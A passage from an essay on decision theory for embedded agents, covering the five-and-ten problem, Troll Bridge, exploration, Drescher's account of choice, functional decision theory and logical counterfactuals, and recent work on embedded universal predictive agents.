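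For the simple programs that Benson-Tilsen studies, something like this rule is the only search strategy that guarantees the best available act whatever the payouts are. The program has to test the highest possible value first for every act. If the system then proved that the program would not do some act, that act would look as good as possible. But Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to be dissatisfied with the rule. The program seems to undermine its own self-knowledge, and nobody has shown that it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. A program that immediately does any act it gives probability 0 may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

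The rule also relies on the system drawing every conclusion that follows from what it has proved. Garrabrant points out in the *Decision Theory* discussion that a prover that doesn't do this might prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the five". The longer statement would not trigger the rule, but it could support the same bad argument.

In a harder case, a program must decide whether to cross a bridge. Crossing is worth 10 and staying is worth 0, but if the program crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the outcome is worth −10. Suppose the program can prove that crossing yields −10. If it crosses anyway, it must also have proved either that crossing yields more than staying or that it will not cross. In both cases its proof system is inconsistent, so the troll destroys the bridge and crossing does yield −10. A proof that crossing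 yields −10 would therefore make that statement true, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and the program stays.

If arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the program could have crossed safely. *Troll Bridge* observes that the program reasons as if it could control whether arithmetic is consistent, which is arguably a mistake. Dorr objected to small miracles on similar grounds, because they let Frank protect a law of physics by withholding a glass of water. Slepnev's rule does not help with the bridge. It prevents the program from proving what it will do, but it doesn't tell the program which facts to hold fixed while considering another action.

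### Exploring at random

If a program cannot work out what the other act would lead to, it could try the act and see. In epsilon-exploration, the program does each act with at least some small probability ε, even if it rates another act higher. This differs from merely being unsure because, as Garrabrant explains, the program does sometimes take the ten, so its uncertainty is justified and it collects evidence.

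Occasionally choosing at random can stop a spurious belief from confirming itself. Suppose the program believes that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0, and it takes the ten with probability ε. It expects an average of 5(1 − ε) = 5 − 5ε, but receives 5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε. The program can learn that its belief is false if it faces the same choice often enough.

The program must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and ignore what it learned. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the program switch to a different act whenever it assigns too high a probability to the act it expects to take. This is a probabilistic rule similar to Slepnev's. Exploration is also risky in practice, since a program that tries everything may eventually try switching itself off.

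More seriously, exploration shows only what happens when the program does an act unpredictably. Garrabrant describes a game in which the program and a predictor each choose heads or tails, and the program wins if their choices match. The predictor knows the probability that the program will choose heads, but not which side it will choose on a given turn. He chooses tails if that probability is at least one half, and heads otherwise.

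Suppose the program chooses heads 99% of the time and explores by choosing tails the other 1%. The predictor always chooses tails, so the program loses whenever it chooses heads and wins whenever it explores. All its evidence favours tails. But if it starts choosing tails 99% of the time, the predictor switches to heads, and the program still wins only 1% of its games. It would do best to choose each side half the time and win half its games, but it can't learn this by comparing the results of individual choices.

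In a more familiar example from Demski and Garrabrant, a program that explores by occasionally acting at random applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. He might hire it even if it will steal on a rare, random occasion, because he can't foresee the theft or because he regards it as an isolated lapse. The program may then learn from exploring that stealing is profitable. But if it adopts stealing as its usual practice, the interviewer will see this in the code and turn it down.

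A causal decision theorist might say that exploration measures the right thing. Like the coin toss in a clinical trial, it separates the act from its usual causes, and Garrabrant accepts that a true source of randomness lets an agent follow CDT. On this view, the trouble comes from treating a fact about single acts as advice about which habits to have. That describes the guard fairly, but the program still needs a way to evaluate habits, which random single acts do not provide.

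An environment can also respond to exploration. Suppose a troll destroys the bridge whenever the program crosses it as an experiment. The program will learn that crossing is bad, although crossing for any other reason would be safe. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers a stronger version in which the troll also punishes any crossing that isn't supported by a record of earlier successes. No program can begin such a record, so none can cross safely. But this removes the paradox, because staying off the bridge is no longer a mistake.

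### Which argument from determinism returns

Of the three arguments from determinism, only the one-act argument comes up again here. According to this argument, there is no fact about what an excluded act would lead to. In the smoker's case, we could answer it by supposing that the laws were slightly different, or that the past was. Neither answer works for a program choosing among outputs of its own code, because any output the code does not return is impossible under any laws and after any past.

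The spurious proof resembles the Lazy Argument but gives it no support. If "if" is read as the material conditional, as it is in the program's proofs, then it is trivially true that a smoker who will live long lives long if she stops and lives long if she goes on. It does not follow that stopping is useless. The five-and-ten program also treats this weak kind of conditional as a guide to action, but its case gives us no reason to think that it would have received $5 whatever it did, because the environment's code pays $10 to any program that returns 10.

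The whole-state argument does not apply here either. It relied on the premise that the laws do not distinguish an act from everything else that helps fix the outcome. But the environment's code explicitly makes the payout depend only on the program's output. A designer can see this immediately and replace the program with a better one.

Even the one-act argument applies here only in part. A small miracle in the circuits could make the machine display "10", and a cashier who pays according to the display would then hand over $10, even though the machine had not run its program correctly. So Lewis's reply still works if we take the option to be a physical event in one machine. But a miracle in this machine would not change the prediction of someone who has run the same code elsewhere. When facing such a predictor, the program must determine whether it is choosing what one machine displays or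 what its code returns wherever it runs.

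## How an embedded agent can represent its options

To choose between outputs, a program has to represent some that its code will never return. The computer scientist Gary Drescher doesn't find this paradoxical. In *Good and Real* (2006), he sketches computational models of choice to show that choice is possible even in a deterministic universe.

Drescher gave a short version of his account in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. In his example, a computer program simulates a world by specifying its initial conditions and how to calculate everything that happens next. An agent in this world has some fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left, and it moves right because it prefers the fruit. On Drescher's account, a machine chooses when it computes what would be the case if it did each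 act, and comparing the results determines what it does.

Choosing is a process, and it can take place even if nothing else could have happened. The agent's program had already determined where it would go, but Drescher argues that denying it chose for that reason is like denying that a motor exerted force because its motion was predetermined. Tom Clark quotes this comparison in his 2006 review of the book.

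Given its program and starting state, the agent will never move left in this world. To reason about moving left, it needs only a representation of that move, not a possible world in which it makes it. The representation is as real as any other part of the computation, and it has effects. The agent's reasoning about the cliff keeps it from going over the edge. Drescher adds that anyone designing agents to achieve goals would make them reason this way, because agents that acted at random or resigned themselves to fate would do worse.

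This explains how a determined agent can use a thought about an excluded act, but not what makes the thought correct. The five-and-ten program also compares two acts and acts on the result, yet it takes the smaller bill. In the simulated world, a programmer could test the agent's reasoning by pausing the simulation, moving the agent to the left and restarting the simulation. If the agent falls, it was correct about the cliff, and moving right was an effective way to avoid falling.

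Drescher does not adopt this test. He mentions Lewis's and Pearl's theories of counterfactuals but says they may not be the right ones for making choices, and he admits he has no full theory of his own. One of his reasons resembles Ahmed's bet on the past. Suppose a state of the universe has property P if the laws lead from it to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If he wants the universe to have had P a billion years ago, he only has to raise his hand. He does not claim to change or cause the past, only to have a choice about it. He thinks this is no stranger than having a choice about his hand, whose position was equally fixed, and he concludes that a choice can have a point even if what it concerns cannot be altered.

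A commenter on the talk thinks the word "inalterability" concedes too much. If determinism is true and someone raises a hand, a lowered hand is incompatible with the laws and the earlier state together, but it is not impossible in itself. This argument works for the hand but not for a program whose output is a mathematical fact, because any other output would be impossible in itself.

Drescher's notion of having a choice may also be too broad. If the smoker in the gene story has a choice about anything linked to her act by a law of nature, she has a choice about her genes. Drescher calls the theory in his book a modified form of evidentialism, and the modification would have to exclude this case.

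### Two copies of one program

The programmer's test also becomes ambiguous when a world contains two copies of the same agent, because it does not tell us whether to move one copy or both. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin. Suppose that the twins are two computers in separate rooms, running the same deterministic code on the same input. Each cares only about its own money. The first machine's payoffs are as follows, and the second's are the mirror image:

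| | Second machine cooperates | Second machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| First machine cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| First machine defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let F be the value that the code returns for this input, A what the first machine does and B what the second does. As long as neither machine malfunctions,

A := F

B := F

In one proposal, the program applies the interventionist model to its physical act, replacing the equation for A and leaving B unchanged. If p is its credence that the other machine cooperates, it expects $1,000,000p from cooperating and $1,000,000p + $1,000 from defecting. It therefore defects. Its copy does the same, so each gets $1,000.

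If we instead set F, both machines cooperate or both defect, so the program compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. Eliezer Yudkowsky first proposed this approach as timeless decision theory, and he and Nate Soares later developed it into functional decision theory (FDT).

If the program follows evidential decision theory, it conditions on A instead of setting any variable. It knows that the machines act alike, so if it learned that it cooperates, it could infer that its copy does too.

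| Method | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the physical act A | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | Defect |
| Set the code's output F | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Cooperate |
| Condition on A | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Cooperate |

The last row assumes that the program has not already ruled out either act, since otherwise one of its values is undefined.

In a 2009 forum post, *Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"*, Anna Salamon also considers setting the agent's "innards", the circuitry between what it senses and what it does. An agent that does this takes one box when a predictor has scanned its brain, because its circuitry physically influenced the scan. But it has no such reason to cooperate with a distant copy, because its circuitry doesn't influence the copy's. To have that reason, it would have to set something it shares with the copy.

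Suppose a technician outside the machine wants the first computer to get as much money as possible. If she can override its output without affecting the second computer, she should make it defect. The model that sets A describes her situation exactly. The program's situation is different because any reasoning that leads it to defect also runs on the second computer.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the first machine still gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the second one does. But this comparison relies on outcomes in which the machines act differently, which can happen only if one of them malfunctions. Whether cooperating is an effective strategy therefore depends on what we count as the program's act. Cooperating costs $1,000 if the act is what one machine does, but gains $999,000 if the act is what the code returns.

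### Setting the output of a decision procedure

The three theories that Yudkowsky and Soares compare differ only in how they calculate the expected value of V, the agent's utility:

EDT: E(V | ACT = a)

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a))

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph showing which variables depend on which. In the last formula, FDT(P, G) stands for the output of the procedure doing the calculation. A program can contain a variable for its own output before computing it, so the formula is not circular. In 2023, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* proposed treating FDT as a version of CDT that chooses a decision rule rather than an act and uses logical instead of physical causation.

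FDT and EDT both recommend cooperating with a copy, but they give different advice about Fisher's smoking gene. Yudkowsky and Soares replace the gene with a lesion. The lesion does not compute an FDT agent's decision, so when she imagines her decision procedure returning a different answer, she holds the lesion fixed and therefore smokes. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled her reasoning, so his model would return a different answer too, and she takes one box.

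This is an advantage for anyone who wants to distinguish effective strategies from good news. FDT seems to distinguish them even in the world with two possible pasts. In the gene story, a smoker with the gene stops and one without it continues. They can't be running the same procedure on the same input, so the gene must alter the procedure or the input. If the smoker supposes that her procedure returned "stop" on her input, nothing follows about whether she has the gene. Stopping is then useless in the gene story and effective in the lung story, as it should be.

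EDT's recommendation also depends on what the agent already believes she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent who is certain she will take two boxes cannot condition on taking one, so she takes two. Likewise, an agent who is certain she will take one box takes one.

FDT's advice is more surprising when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Suppose the million is in its box if and only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees the million. Under CDT and EDT she should take both boxes, since she knows what is in them. Drescher, Yudkowsky and Soares say she should take only the million. They reason that if her decision procedure returned "take both" on this input, the predictor would have foreseen that and left the box empty.

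Yudkowsky and Soares defend this advice by comparing the agent with a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue him only if he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. After he arrives, he gains nothing by paying, but people who would not pay rarely get a lift. Causal decision theorists can reply, as they do about one-boxing, that a useful disposition may still lead to an irrational act. FDT is also demanding when the boxes are transparent, because to evaluate taking both, the agent must suppose that a box she can see is full would be empty.

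### What runs the same algorithm?

To use FDT, we must know which things depend on the output of the agent's procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. The calculators may differ in design, but if they work properly, both show 7336. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other.

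A commenter on Salamon's post describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor looks only at a coloured dot on the agent's forehead. A red dot has always accompanied a mental dysfunction that makes people take one box, and a blue dot has accompanied a working brain. The dot does not compute anyone's decision, so he thinks the forerunner of functional decision theory would recommend taking both boxes. If the predictor had instead simulated the agent's reasoning, the theory would recommend taking one box, even though the two predictors may be equally accurate.

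Other cases fall between the dot and the simulation. Suppose a predictor scans the agent's brain for a physical state that leads, by the laws of nature, to one-boxing, without simulating anything or following any of her reasons. FDT gives opposite advice depending on whether his scanner computes her decision procedure or detects something more like the smoking gene, and physics alone does not determine which it does.

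Another commenter on Salamon's post compared "platonic" computations to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies released. He would rather compare two physical processes directly, just as we can see that two plants are alike without supposing that both copy an ideal plant. He added that we may not be able to tell whether two programs always return the same results. The reply was that a "platonic computation" is just the abstract pattern of someone's reasoning, as opposed to the particles that carry it out, so nobody needs a separate mathematical realm. This makes the idea less mysterious, but we still have to decide how much of the pattern two processes must share to count as the same computation.

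Even if we know which machines run the algorithm, we have to say what would follow if it returned a different output. Jessica Taylor notes in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that a world where this happened would be contradictory, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. We could derive that the copy cooperates, that it defects, and that 6288 + 1048 = 5.

FDT needs a restricted set of consequences, in which the copy's output changes but the sum does not. A graph of logical dependence would provide this, much as Pearl's graphs do for physical causes. In Pearl's graphs, we can learn which way an arrow points by setting one variable and watching another, but we can't set the value of a mathematical function. True mathematical statements also all hold in the same possible worlds, so we can't look for a world where one holds and another doesn't. The inhabitants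 of the world with two possible pasts had the same difficulty with the gene and the clear lungs.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. But they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also doesn't need to evaluate every impossible supposition, only how things like a prediction of her act would change if her procedure returned something else. People are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them.

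This reply shows that people can reason usefully from suppositions that may be impossible. But mathematicians who suppose a conjecture is false usually want to know what they can prove from that, and if they reach an absurdity, they conclude the supposition was wrong. They are not asking which other mathematical facts would have stayed the same. The reply would be stronger if we had a standard for judging whether a technique answers that question correctly. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that no fully satisfactory formalization of logical counterfactuals existed, and the 2023 paper on causal graphs still called for a formal theory of logical causality.

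Taylor's alternatives are to deny that counterfactuals exist or to let the agent's beliefs about its own source code vary with its choice. On the second alternative, a program that considers cooperating supposes that it has always had code that leads it to cooperate. The world it imagines is consistent. Like Dorr's approach, this changes an earlier fact instead of breaking a law, and it has a similar problem: we still have to decide when the difference in the code began. A copy of the program has the new code only if the difference began before the copy was made. Taylor also notes in the discussion of her post that some ways of imagining different code are "stupid", such as inserting special cases, and that an agent using them could do badly in an environment like the troll's bridge.

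### Determinism first, or choice first?

The dispute over logical counterfactuals led two writers on the forum LessWrong to disagree about where an account of choice should begin. Chris Leong's *Decisions: Ontologically Shifting to Determinism* starts from determinism. He thinks our everyday idea of a decision assumes both that our choices are not predetermined and that the past and present are fixed independently of what we choose. In his view, these assumptions conflict with scientific evidence that each brain state leads to only one choice, and he rejects the first.

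Leong treats counterfactuals as constructions that let us keep comparing options after this change of view, not as descriptions of alternatives that were ever open. The usual causal counterfactuals are inconsistent because they combine a new choice with an old brain state, but they work well when the inconsistency doesn't affect the decision. It does affect the decision when a predictor has examined the agent's code. Leong therefore changes everything earlier that would have to differ for the agent to choose that option, so that each option has its own consistent universe. He pictures the choice as if someone outside these universes were selecting the best one.

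Leong argues that we can harmlessly imagine that the outside chooser has free will in the everyday sense, because her own past has no effect on what happens inside any of the universes. This is his reply to the worry that he has only moved the problem to her. He accepts that his reply keeps part of the everyday picture of free will, and he doubts that we could do without it.

Leong's method works for the two copies, because the one consistent universe in which both cooperate is better than the one in which both defect. But in the gene story it gives the wrong answer for the smoker, as Dorr's theory does, because she has the gene in the only consistent universe in which she stops. Leong says he would consider changing only some of the past if he could see how. He also leaves open which variables depend on the agent's decision, which we would need to know to distinguish the smoking gene from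 the predictor.

Taylor starts from the standpoint of an agent who can make choices. Without that assumption, she argues, we could score each act, but there would be no sense in which an agent "can" choose the highest-scoring one, and we would have no reason to want a theory of decision. She then asks which claims about physics an agent can accept from this standpoint. She thinks the standpoint rules out some very basic forms of determinism but is compatible with physical causation, even when the agent applies it to herself. To avoid contradictions, the agent must distinguish "my action" from "the action of the computer embodying me", and interventions on one from interventions on the other.

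Leong questions whether the options need to be real for deliberation to work. He suggests that evolution gave us instincts for imagining alternatives, and that these instincts contain useful lessons about how to act. If so, we can explain why we compare options even if only one of them was possible. Drescher's example of the agent beside the cliff supports this view, since the agent benefits from thinking about a move that its world never allows.

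Taylor is right that a decision theory must apply to someone who treats several acts as open, as Ramsey also thought. This does not show that determinism is false, because an agent can treat an act as open while deliberating even if the laws of nature exclude it. It also does not settle what the agent should hold fixed. Even if she distinguishes her choice from her computer's physical act, she still has to decide whether choosing to cooperate would affect one computer or two.

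### Agents that predict their own actions

Some recent work on learning agents gives the agent beliefs about its own acts without using logical counterfactuals. AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, predicts only its environment. According to Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its actions and perceptions together, as a single sequence. But the resulting agent is harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers, so it has no correct hypothesis about itself and therefore fails to learn from certain sequences.

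Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a theory of such agents and construct a version that avoids this problem. They define a universe as a probability distribution over entire histories of actions and perceptions, so each universe includes the agent. The agent spreads its credence over many universes and revises it after each action as well as each perception. Averaging over them gives two sets of probabilities:

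- the self-model, ρ(a | h), which is how likely the agent thinks it is to do a after the history h;
- the environment model, ρ(e | h, a), which is how likely it thinks it is to perceive e after doing a.

To evaluate a policy, the agent replaces the self-model with that policy and leaves the environment model unchanged. A policy with the highest expected reward by this calculation is an "embedded best response". The calculation conditions on acts, so it is a form of EDT.

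The theory relies on two main assumptions. The agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive weight to the universe it inhabits. They contain a "grain of uncertainty" if they give every finite history, and every action after it, a positive probability. Including one universe where everything happens at random among the agent's hypotheses satisfies the second assumption. The first is much harder to satisfy when agents predict one another, because adding a hypothesis about one agent may change what another does. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a predictor that can make consistent predictions about universes containing programs that use the same predictor.

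They prove that agents with a grain of truth come to play approximately what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts correlate with those of others. This allows two copies of an agent to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents also have reason to expect such correlations, because they consider simpler universes more likely, and a universe whose agents share code has a shorter description.

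The grain of uncertainty ensures that the agent can always condition on an act, but not that it gets a sensible answer. Take the two machines again, and suppose that the first program's beliefs are as follows:

| Universe | Credence | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies defect | 0.98999 | defects | defects |
| The first machine malfunctions | 0.01 | cooperates | defects |
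| Everything is random | 0.00001 | 50% chance of each | 50% chance of each |

If the program supposes that it cooperates, it concludes that it has almost certainly malfunctioned. The probability that its copy cooperates is then 0.0000025/0.010005, or about 0.025%, so it expects about $250 from cooperating. It expects about $1,002.50 from defecting, so it defects.

Its beliefs satisfy both assumptions. If the copy has the same beliefs, it also defects, so the true universe is the one in which both copies defect. The program correctly predicts what it will do and see. It is wrong only about what would have happened if the code had returned "cooperate", and it never sees anything that would correct this mistake. The convergence theorem allows such cases because a subjective equilibrium depends on each agent's own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues also define an equilibrium that uses the true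 similarities between agents, but show that agents approach it only under additional conditions.

Their construction lets agents predict one another consistently even though each is part of what the others predict. It avoids the problem of logical counterfactuals because the agent never supposes that its actual code returned something else. Instead, the agent treats an unexpected act as evidence that it is in a different universe, perhaps with a different program in its place. Meulemans and colleagues set FDT aside as hard to formalize in their setting. They choose to condition on acts because this makes new kinds of cooperation possible and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support causal interventions. But an agent that conditions on its acts would still give up smoking in the gene story because not smoking is evidence that it lacks the gene,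 even though quitting cannot change whether it has the gene.
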